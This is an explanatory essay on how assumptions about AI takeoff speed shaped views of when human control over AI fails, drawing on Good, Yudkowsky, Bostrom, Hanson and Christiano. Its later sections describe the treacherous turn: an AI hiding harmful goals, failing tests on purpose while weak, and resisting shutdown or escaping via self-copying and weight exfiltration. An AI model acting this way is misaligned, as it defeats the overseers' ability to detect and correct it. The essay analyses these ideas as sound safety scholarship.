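# How takeoff-speed assumptions shaped where the AI control threshold was placed

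## Human-level AI, superintelligence and the point where control fails

In 2008 Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who had taught mathematics and computer science, asked whether computers will ever be as smart as humans. He wrote that the best answer is probably "Yes, but only briefly." His essay appeared in *The Singularity*, a special report by Zorpette and Horgan (2008) and other contributors in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The title refers to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and Vinge said he would be surprised if this had not happened by 2030.

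Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, want to know how capable an AI has to be before people can no longer control it. How much this threshold matters depends on how long AI takes to go from human ability to far beyond it. If the change happens over a weekend, the hour at which control fails hardly matters. If it takes ten years, people have to live and work with all the systems in between, and they need to know which of those they can still control.

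In that remark, Vinge assumes that machines will not stall at the human level and will pass it quickly. He had told Wired in a 1995 interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, that it is only a small leap from machines as smart as humans to machines that are smarter. A small leap need not be quick, but he gave separate reasons to expect speed. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces the passage of his 2008 essay in which he imagines a research group trying variants of a theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours. He pointed to the Slammer worm, malicious software that spread very fast, and to early humans, who changed their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. Both are analogies. Copying a finished program, as a worm does, is much easier than inventing a better mind,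 and the rise of humans took far longer than a few hours.

Vinge did not treat takeoff speed as settled. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005) contrasts a hard takeoff, lasting perhaps less than 100 hours and arriving without obvious precursors, with a soft one that takes years and might leave people arguing about when it began and ended. He was hopeful about the soft takeoff, but he compared the hard one to an avalanche or an earthquake, quite possibly beyond any rational planning. He had already linked speed to control in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, which describes a change "perhaps in the blink of an eye" and a runaway beyond hope of control. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum as Vinge, expected machines to become more intelligent generation by generation, so the singularity would be a period rather than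 an event.

### Human level, superintelligence and takeoff

Human-level AI does most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, sets a similar bar for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which it defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Forecast dates depend heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the study discusses, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Even for a single definition, changing how the question was framed could move the estimate by ten to fifteen years.

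*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, sets a higher bar. It addresses AI that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

Superintelligence, also called "strongly superhuman AI", is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Shah and colleagues found no principled reason why AI should stop improving once it matches the most capable people. They also point out that even automating today's human abilities, then running them at much larger scale and speed, could produce results beyond anything people accomplish. The boundary between human-level AI and superintelligence is therefore blurred, because a million fast copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer might achieve what no group of engineers could.

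Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In the reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, takeoff ends when the AI is both superintelligent and capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. That builds the loss of human control into the definition, which is confusing unless superintelligence and loss of control arrive together. It is better to define takeoff as ending at superintelligence, and to ask separately who is in control at that point.

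A fast takeoff, also known as a hard takeoff or "FOOM", lasts minutes to weeks, while a slow takeoff lasts years or longer. Definitions vary, however. On LessWrong, a takeoff lasting some months counts as hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses his own clock-time categories, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff by economic growth. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) cautions that takeoff speed is the rate at which the AI's intelligence changes, and that people may misjudge it if they go by how fast the world around them seems to change.

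### Loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. Published definitions share this idea but differ in scope and in how severe the loss must be. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a stricter definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. They focus on AI that actively undermines control, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people passively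 cede control.

These differences affect where writers say control fails. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, compared published definitions of loss of control and found no agreement even on how capable the AI must be. Some writers seem to require an AI more intelligent than humans, and others explicitly refer to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A writer who includes superintelligence in the definition has decided where control fails before looking at any evidence.

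Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases of loss of control by severity and persistence. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is extreme and permanent, such as human extinction. An AI could plausibly cause a bounded loss long before it could cause a strict one, so two people can disagree about the danger point simply because they have different disasters in mind.

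The control threshold is the capability level at which loss of control becomes likely, given the safeguards in place. Nobody has measured it. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about which combination or level of capabilities an AI would need for loss of control to occur.

### Speed and continuity

People often use "slow", "gradual" and "continuous" interchangeably, which has caused a lot of trouble. Speed is how much capability changes per unit of time. Continuity is whether it changes without large jumps above the earlier trend. Progress can be both continuous and very fast. If a capability index rose 10% every day, no single day would bring a surprise, yet after thirty days the index would be more than seventeen times its starting value. Progress can also be slow but discontinuous, if AI stands still for five years, jumps, and then stands still for another five.

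Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) separates several ideas that the word "takeoff" tends to combine. Carlsmith writes that the move from some level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one can be fast and still continue earlier trends. It can also happen without any single group being far ahead of the others, and without AI improving AI. He adds that serious risks can arise even if the move is neither fast nor sudden.

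Shah and colleagues build their safety plan on this distinction. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capability will not make large jumps as long as its inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow fairly gradually. They assume no limit on the rate of progress in calendar time. The inputs could grow much faster, for instance if AI took over research, and capability would then rise very quickly even though its relation to the inputs remained smooth.

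If takeoff is continuous, each new system resembles the one before it, so engineers can learn something about the next system by testing safeguards on the current one. The speed of takeoff determines how long they have to act on what they learn.

*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a LessWrong post, argues that a "slow" takeoff can reach a given capability sooner than a "fast" one. The author prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". In a smooth takeoff, the post argues, developers use each generation of AI tools to build more AI, whereas in a sharp one they do not seriously apply AI to AI development until near the end. The author worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have plenty of time.

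### The human-level window

The human-level window is the time between the arrival of human-level AI and the crossing of the control threshold. As a formula:

W = t(control fails) − t(human level)

Here t stands for a date. If people lose control four years after AI reaches human level, W is four years. W is zero if both happen at once, which could result from very fast progress or from a single jump from below human level to above the control threshold, however slow progress had been before the jump. W is negative if control fails before AI matches people across most cognitive work. If people never lose control, the window stays open.

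Suppose, using invented numbers, that control fails at a capability level three years of ordinary progress above human level. The window then lasts three years at the ordinary pace, 3.6 months at ten times that pace, and about 11 days at a hundred times. In general, if the threshold lies *d* years of ordinary progress above human level and AI improves at *k* times the ordinary pace, the window is W = *d*/*k* years.

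Now suppose that the threshold was in the wrong place, and control really fails only one year of ordinary progress above human level.

| Pace of progress | Window with the threshold at 3 years | Window with the threshold at 1 year | How much earlier control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 times ordinary | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 100 times ordinary | 11 days | just under 4 days | about a week |

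The error about capability is the same in every row. At the ordinary pace of progress, it means losing two years in which a government could pass a law and researchers could test a new safeguard on several generations of AI. At a hundred times that pace, it means losing a week, which is hardly enough time to establish what is going on. The exact position of the threshold therefore matters in practice only when progress is slow enough for people to use the extra time.

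That conclusion assumes that the people controlling AI keep working at human speed. The longer window is three times the shorter one in every row, so if safety work sped up as much as AI progress, the threefold difference would matter as much at the fast pace as at the slow one. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will have to do some of the safety research so that people can still notice and react to new problems when progress accelerates.

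The example also holds the pace constant. Suppose instead that the first year's worth of progress above human level takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. The window is 21 months long, and lowering the threshold from three years' worth of progress to one makes control fail nine months earlier. Anyone who estimates the window's length from the initial pace will overestimate it if AI progress is speeding up.

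### Two limits of the picture

AI systems are better at some tasks than others, so their capability does not fit on the single scale used in the formula. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged", noting that in early 2026 leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Such a system has no obvious date at which it "reaches human level".

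The abilities that bear on control are just as mixed. Bengio and colleagues list seven, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight and an AI's ability to make and maintain copies of itself. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested two models on the steps involved in self-copying, they did well at obtaining computing power but much less consistently at other steps. An AI could also excel at the dangerous skills while lagging behind people elsewhere, which is one way for W to turn negative. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* singles out systems with frontier-level skill in cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for continuous monitoring in case they could power fully autonomous agents in that domain.

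The threshold depends on the safeguards around an AI as well as on the AI itself. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control requires sufficient capability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives the AI the opportunity. Stix and colleagues divide the setting into what people use the system for and where, the resources through which it can act on the world, and what it is authorised to do. Shah and colleagues give the example of network-scanning tools, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

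The threshold can rise with better safeguards or fall through carelessness. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push companies and governments to give AI broader permissions and use it where the stakes are higher. A firm that gives an AI agent control of its cloud accounts may quickly lower the threshold without any change in the AI.

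## How a fast takeoff merged human-level AI and superintelligence

The best-known early writers on AI risk expected AI to spend almost no time at human level. A human-level AI can do AI research, and if it uses that ability to improve itself, it may not stay at human level for long.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave this argument its classic form. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, expected an "explosion" as soon as a machine was good enough to design an even better one. He thought it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

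Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article on Gizmodo points out that books and papers about the singularity almost always omit this condition, along with the opening sentence of Good's essay, which made human survival depend on building such a machine early. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), for example, ends the quotation just before the condition.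 Yet the condition is Good's whole answer to the problem of control, since he expected people to build the machine first and then learn from it how to control it. That can only work if the machine is already docile, so its builders have to make it docile before they can ask for its help.

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion began with a machine far more intelligent than any human. But an AI that designs AI about as well as the best human designers can start the same cycle of self-improvement. Later writers therefore moved the starting point down to roughly human level, and in doing so linked human-level AI to superintelligence.

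The argument includes no claim about how fast machines would improve. Each new generation might take ten years to design, or improve on its predecessor by less and less. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds two units, so ability levels off instead of exploding.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, framed this gap as a problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If an AI uses its intelligence to improve its own intelligence, how much further improvement does the gain lead to? The philosopher David Chalmers had identified the same central question, whether a given increase in intelligence lets a system design successors that are better by an equal amount.

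Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced through the fissions it caused. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

Fermi's team raised *k* by slowly pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons. When *k* reached 1.0006, the neutron count began to double every two minutes. The team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, enough time for the count to double fourteen times and grow about sixteen thousand-fold. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from fission products that took a while to break down. The "prompt" neutrons, which fission releases at once, gave a *k* of only 0.9946 by themselves.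 If they alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

Yudkowsky says he does not intend Fermi's uranium pile as an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. The example does show that a tiny difference in returns can separate a process that people can manage by hand from one that they cannot. Fermi also had a theory that let him calculate between which two layers of bricks the pile would become self-sustaining, but nobody can calculate the point at which an AI's improvements would begin to sustain themselves. An AI might also try to undo a control placed on it, whereas a uranium pile does not push out an absorbing rod.

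Yudkowsky then describes three possible futures. If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On this view, most problems need exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in performance, so the return on an amount of work *w* grows only as its logarithm. A million units of work return about 13.8 units, the natural logarithm of a million. Reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the next return by only roughly 0.00001, so the process stalls. Engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would accomplish little more than one, and it would be cheaper to employ people.

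If *k* is just above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would take over this work gradually, and no single AI would matter much compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view, without confirmation, to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year. The upheaval would be unprecedented, but people would have some chance to react.

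A prompt *k* far above 1 gives the "intelligence explosion" that Yudkowsky expected. Humans have invented farming, science and computers, but have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computing power. In his scenario, these quick improvements enable it to predict how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make the molecules to order, and uses the results to build its own molecular factories.

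Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as the step before it, so intelligence does not seem to become exponentially harder to improve. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. The evidence covers progress up to the human level, and reveals little about whether further progress is equally easy. It also comes from blind selection among genes, and different things may be difficult for engineers or an AI.

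Speed depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on the returns, as with the delayed neutrons in Chicago. If each round multiplies an AI's ability by 1.1 and takes a day, its ability doubles in just over a week. If each round instead doubles its ability but requires a new chip factory that takes three years to build, people have three years between doublings. Yudkowsky's fast takeoff therefore requires both high returns and improvements that the AI can make without waiting for the outside world.

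### How far apart are an ordinary person and a genius?

In 2013 the institute published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of the blog posts in which the two men had argued over takeoff in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected AI to rise to vastly superhuman ability within "weeks or hours" rather than years or decades.

Yudkowsky (2006) also argued for a short passage through the human level without relying on a feedback loop. In a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that people misjudge the scale of intelligence by putting the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale of all possible minds, the two are almost at the same point, with chimpanzees and mice some way below. An AI that moved steadily up this scale would look merely stupid for a long time, then go from below the dullest human to above Einstein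 in perhaps a month. Bostrom (2014) quotes the passage in *Superintelligence* and adds that building a machine as clever as the village idiot will almost certainly take longer than improving it until it is much smarter than any human.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI improves at a constant pace and takes thirty years to get from mouse to village idiot. If the distance from village idiot to Einstein is 1% as long, AI crosses the whole human range in under four months, even though its progress never speeds up.

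The weak point is using brain design to measure the distance between Einstein and the village idiot. They are close on that measure because human brains have nearly the same design. But how long AI takes to get from one level to the other depends on how much research and computing power the step requires, which can't be determined by comparing brain designs. An AI slightly cleverer than Einstein is also not yet a superintelligence, and the remaining progress needs a separate argument.

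### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom supplied that argument in a form that separates the two things at issue:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R. Bostrom calls the equation merely qualitative, since nobody has specified units for any of its terms.

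The effort to improve the AI comes from three places: the AI itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. At first the AI contributes almost nothing. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. From then on, any gain in the AI's ability adds to the effort that produces the next gain.

In the simplest case, people outside the system apply constant effort and recalcitrance is also constant, so intelligence grows by the same amount every month. If it doubles in the first eighteen months, it takes another eighteen to reach three times its original level.

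If the AI does all the work and applies its whole intelligence to it, then O = I. If recalcitrance also stays at a constant *k* (unrelated to the reactor's *k*), the equation becomes dI/dt = I/*k*. Its solution is exponential growth, I = A·e^(t/*k*), where A is the starting level. Intelligence doubles at regular intervals, which could be seconds if the improvements happen at electronic speed, or could be years.

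In the remaining case, recalcitrance falls as the system improves, and Bostrom supposes that it is inversely proportional to intelligence, R = 1/I. Under a constant outside effort *c*, this already gives exponential growth, dI/dt = *c*I, and he sets the doubling time at eighteen months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software combined. At the crossover, the AI's own effort equals *c*, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (*c* + I)·I. The next four doublings take 7.5, 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Eighteen months after the crossover, the formula gives infinite intelligence, so physical limits must have broken the assumptions before then.

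| Who supplies the effort | Recalcitrance | Kind of growth | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside, at a constant rate | Constant | Linear | About 1,500 years |
| The AI itself | Constant | Exponential | About 15 years |
| People outside, at a constant rate | Falls as intelligence rises | Exponential | About 15 years |
| The AI and people outside, from the crossover | Falls as intelligence rises | Faster than exponential | Just under 18 months |

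The first three rows assume that the first doubling takes eighteen months. An AI that improves itself at constant recalcitrance then needs fifteen years to become a thousand times more capable, so a feedback loop alone does not make a takeoff fast. Even in the most explosive row, this takes a year and a half. The AI needs about fifteen and a half months to become ten times as capable as it was at the crossover, but only two and a half more to become a thousand times as capable, so observers who judged the danger by the first year would be badly misled.

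### Would improvement be easy at the human level?

The argument therefore depends on recalcitrance, and Bostrom offers several reasons why it might be low just when AI reaches the human level. Programmers might be missing one key insight, and finding it could take the AI from below human level to far above it. Computing power might already be available for a program that has proved useful. A system that runs on a single personal computer could be scaled up a thousandfold for about a million dollars, although he concedes that one already running on a supercomputer could not. The AI might also still have a lot to learn from reading. Bostrom imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads far faster, and that masters the Library of Congress within weeks.

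*Superintelligence 6*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, argues that the reasoning is weak. An AI that could read so fast would presumably have read most of the internet before it reached human level, and if extra hardware is cheap and useful, its developers would surely have bought it earlier. Unread text and extra hardware make a takeoff fast only if they are still unused when the AI reaches human level. The objection has held up, since developers trained language models on vast amounts of internet text long before the models could do a skilled person's work.

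The guide also questions how soon an AI would reach the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend half a percent of their working time searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Google's output does feed back into its work, but too slowly to be a concern. Something much more unusual would have to happen for an AI project to produce more of the useful inputs to its own progress than the rest of the world does, and the guide argues that Bostrom has not shown it would.

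*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) challenges the assumption about the other half of the fraction, recalcitrance, which is how hard it is to make the AI more intelligent. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, because the AI finds the easy improvements first, then the growing difficulty cancels out the growing effort, and intelligence increases at a roughly constant rate instead of exploding. In an intermediate case, where recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence, the intelligence of an AI doing all its own research grows with the square of time, which is accelerating but slower than exponential.

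Benthall argues that prediction, a central part of intelligence, has high recalcitrance, meaning that it is hard to improve. An AI can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only until it reaches the limits of its hardware. Beyond that it needs better data and more machines, which it has to get from the outside world. But these limits would slow a takeoff only if they were near, and an AI could already be far above human ability when it reached them all. Benthall also wrongly states that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discusses diminishing returns at length and holds that a fast takeoff could happen even with moderately rising recalcitrance, if effort grew quickly enough.

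In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, which he does not rule out. He defines a slow takeoff as taking decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days, though elsewhere in the book he extends "fast" to include weeks. He had already suggested in an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might be "a matter of days rather than years".

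Bostrom chose these categories because they differ in what people could do. In a slow takeoff, people can try one approach after another, train experts and negotiate treaties. Most preparations made beforehand will turn out to be obsolete. In a moderate takeoff, they can use existing institutions and security systems but have little time to develop new ones. In a fast takeoff, they might just manage a simple action planned in advance, but otherwise they depend on preparations already in place.

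### Hanson's objection

The equation describes one system outpacing everyone else. Hanson doubted that innovation works this way. In the opening posts of his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagines a company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most of the world's industries. He asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

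Hanson then describes a real attempt. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team developed the mouse and an early hypertext system, and in 1968 demonstrated them, along with video conferencing and email, to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone then what computers would make possible, and he was working with what Hanson calls the most powerful invention of the century. Yet the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

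Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He listed more than a dozen conditions that affect how far the best competitor can get ahead of the others. The lead is larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if past success makes further success easier, and smaller if rivals can copy the leader's work or use the same standards. Farming and industry had spread with much less inequality between winners and losers than earlier transitions, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking. He thought this boded well for the future.

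Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He cared most about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work or changes how the competitor itself is built. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools didn't change his team's brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself. Later in the debate, he argued that a process that feeds back on itself this way will probably either peter out or explode. A gentle takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason why they should.

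Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why AIs should accumulate more of an advantage than teams of humans with tools. Their underlying disagreement was about what limits progress. If the limit is the quality of the researchers' minds, an AI that improves its own mind removes it, and Engelbart's failure is irrelevant. If progress depends on slowly accumulating small discoveries, many of which require trials in the world, even a brilliant AI has to wait for them or make them one by one. The claim that a gentle takeoff needs a special coincidence is also too strong, because an AI doing all its own research at constant recalcitrance grows exponentially, with a doubling time that can be anything from seconds to decades. Paul Christiano later made a much fuller case for gradual progress.

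### Why control would fail at superintelligence

Takeoff speed mattered to the argument about control because it affected how large a lead the first project would have. Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a technological and general lead large enough for complete world domination. Whether a project gets one depends on whether it completes its takeoff before its closest rival starts. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the great powers competed to develop in the twentieth century. The second country was between one month (putting a person into space) and sixty months (missiles with several independently targeted warheads) behind the first. If those gaps are typical, a takeoff lasting days would almost always leave one AI with no close rival, while a takeoff lasting decades would leave many projects advancing at the same time.

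How the leading AI uses its advantage depends on its goals. Bostrom argues that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that most goals give an AI reason to acquire resources and remove threats to itself, which could include humans. Law and economic pressure would not restrain the leading AI, because sanctions work only where there is some balance of power. He therefore warns against relying on social constraints in any fast or moderate takeoff where the winner takes all.

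He worries much less about weaker systems, which he describes as easy to control and able to do little damage. In his account, failure therefore comes late, when the AI is strong enough that human opposition no longer matters.

Bostrom argues that testing an AI in a closed environment, and releasing it only if it behaves well, could fail to reveal its real goals before then. He calls the problem the "treacherous turn". An AI with harmful goals, if it is clever enough, will see that good behaviour is its best way of getting released, so it cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. While it is weak, it may also fail some of the harder tests on purpose so that its progress alarms nobody. Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become smarter. Engineers conclude from solid data that smarter AI is safer, but past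 some point smarter AI becomes more dangerous.

*Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the point at which an AI can take what it wants by force from the point at which it can resist being shut down or having its goals changed. To carry out the turn, an AI must also be able to recognize that hiding its intentions would help it, and then hide them convincingly. It presumably needs these skills before it can win an open conflict, because otherwise people would discover its intentions and stop it.

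Takeoff speed also matters to the treacherous turn, more than Bostrom's presentation suggests. If AI improves over many years, some systems should at some stage try to deceive their makers and do it badly. Researchers could catch them, study them and develop better tests. If AI goes from harmless to overwhelming in a few days, hardly anybody will see that stage. The treacherous turn is therefore most convincing as a reason to distrust all earlier evidence when takeoff is fast. It could still happen in a slower takeoff, but people would have chances to spot it coming.

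### The threshold and the deadline

The classic texts set the control threshold at the capability level of superintelligence, but they urged people to finish the safety work by an earlier deadline, before anyone had built human-level AI. These positions are consistent if the takeoff is fast.

Suppose that the safety work takes three years at human speed and that control fails at superintelligence, however fast the takeoff. If AI becomes superintelligent two weeks after reaching human level, people have to do about 99% of the work before human-level AI exists. If the takeoff lasts one year, they have to do two thirds of it beforehand. If it lasts ten years, they could in principle start when human-level AI arrives and finish with seven years to spare.

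Bostrom sometimes separates reaching superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. His argument that a fast takeoff leaves people dependent on earlier preparations, because they have no time to make new ones, is about timing. But his chapter on control treats the two as the same event. He writes there that a control method must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because people cannot add one after it has gained a decisive strategic advantage. By his own analysis the two need not coincide, since in a slow takeoff several projects could approach superintelligence together without any of them being able to dominate the rest.

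In his final chapter, Bostrom asks researchers to concentrate on problems that must be solved before the intelligence explosion. This deadline is earlier still, because the explosion comes before the superintelligence it produces. It is also closer to the point at which AI reaches human level, although he gives no new reason to think that control fails there.

Later writers could easily confuse human-level AI with superintelligence. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky the view that, once an AI passes a certain threshold and begins to improve itself, it develops so rapidly that its creators can no longer change its goals. On this reading, control fails when self-improvement takes off, before the AI has surpassed humans. But the creators might be unable to act for two quite different reasons. They might run out of time, or the AI might already be able to resist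 them.

To separate the two, suppose somebody could freeze the AI's abilities at that moment for five years while it kept running. If its creators could use those years to correct its goals, the AI had not yet crossed the control threshold, and they had lacked only time. If it could fend off every attempt, it had already crossed the threshold. Someone who expected superintelligence within days had little practical reason to ask which case applied, because either way the advice was to finish the safety work first.

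## The case for continuous progress and the record of the language-model years

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued against the view that AI would pass from human level to superintelligence within days. He argued that AI would transform the world economy before anyone built a superintelligence. He expected weaker systems with very large effects to come first, so people would see them and could react, but he did not promise that takeoff would be safe or even leisurely. Some readers on LessWrong credited the post with changing many people's minds, though one was less convinced of gradual progress after reading it.

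### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because it is usually easier to figure out how to build a worse version of something. He expected this slightly worse AI to already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as its successor. If both claims are true, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that other AI has already transformed. He thought the gap between the two AIs would probably be years, rather than months or decades.

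The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Nearly every invention had a slightly worse predecessor, if one counts failed prototypes from shortly before. But a predecessor gives people more time only if it is useful and arrives well before the finished invention.

Christiano expected continuous progress because of financial incentives. If a company could raise a large sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, and collecting half a year of enormous profits. Developers are trying to make AI useful, so they would already have made any trivial change that made their product ten times better. He also thought that a new technology generally starts out worse than the one it replaces, and that in big industries investors notice the new technology well before it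 becomes the better one.

That argument depends on how one defines a field. At the time of the Wright brothers, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any sudden breakthrough, a defender of gradual progress could say that few people had been working on that part of the field. The rule is therefore hard to refute, and it is also hard to use for predicting whether progress will be gradual.

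Christiano treated self-improvement the same way. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should appear before one that is great at it, so the feedback loop would start early and be weak at first. He still expected the loop to end in runaway growth.

### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

To make the disagreement checkable, Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The two periods must not overlap, because otherwise every one-year doubling would meet the definition. World output now grows by just under 3% a year, which doubles it in about 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense could be the fastest economic change in history, and Christiano warned that people could easily mishandle it if they had not prepared.

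*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the two men's later debate, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff, by his economic definition, about one chance in three. He gave perhaps 10–20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky expected.

AI can improve gradually and still fail the test, a flaw that the LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose people produce 100 units every year and AI's output is added to theirs. If AI's output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 units to 300. In the four years before that, the total rose from about 101 to 200, and a little ordinary growth would make that a full doubling. But if AI's output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only 12.5 units, and the total has risen by just 12.5%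 over the previous four years. AI's growth is smooth in both cases, but the second counts as a fast takeoff.

History contains possible exceptions too. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled without an earlier doubling that took up to four times as long. In one dataset it found two, both between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, roughly when farming began. Christiano doubted the figures, and estimates of Stone Age world output do deserve some doubt. World output has not come near 19% annual growth since his post, so his prediction remains untested.

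### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined how often technologies had jumped ahead of their past trends. It covered 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

The researchers collected candidates from memory, online searches and other people's suggestions, then looked for historical data on each. For every new record, they calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a technology had been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new machine reaches 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so it came 95 years early. They called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it was worth more. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was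 clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

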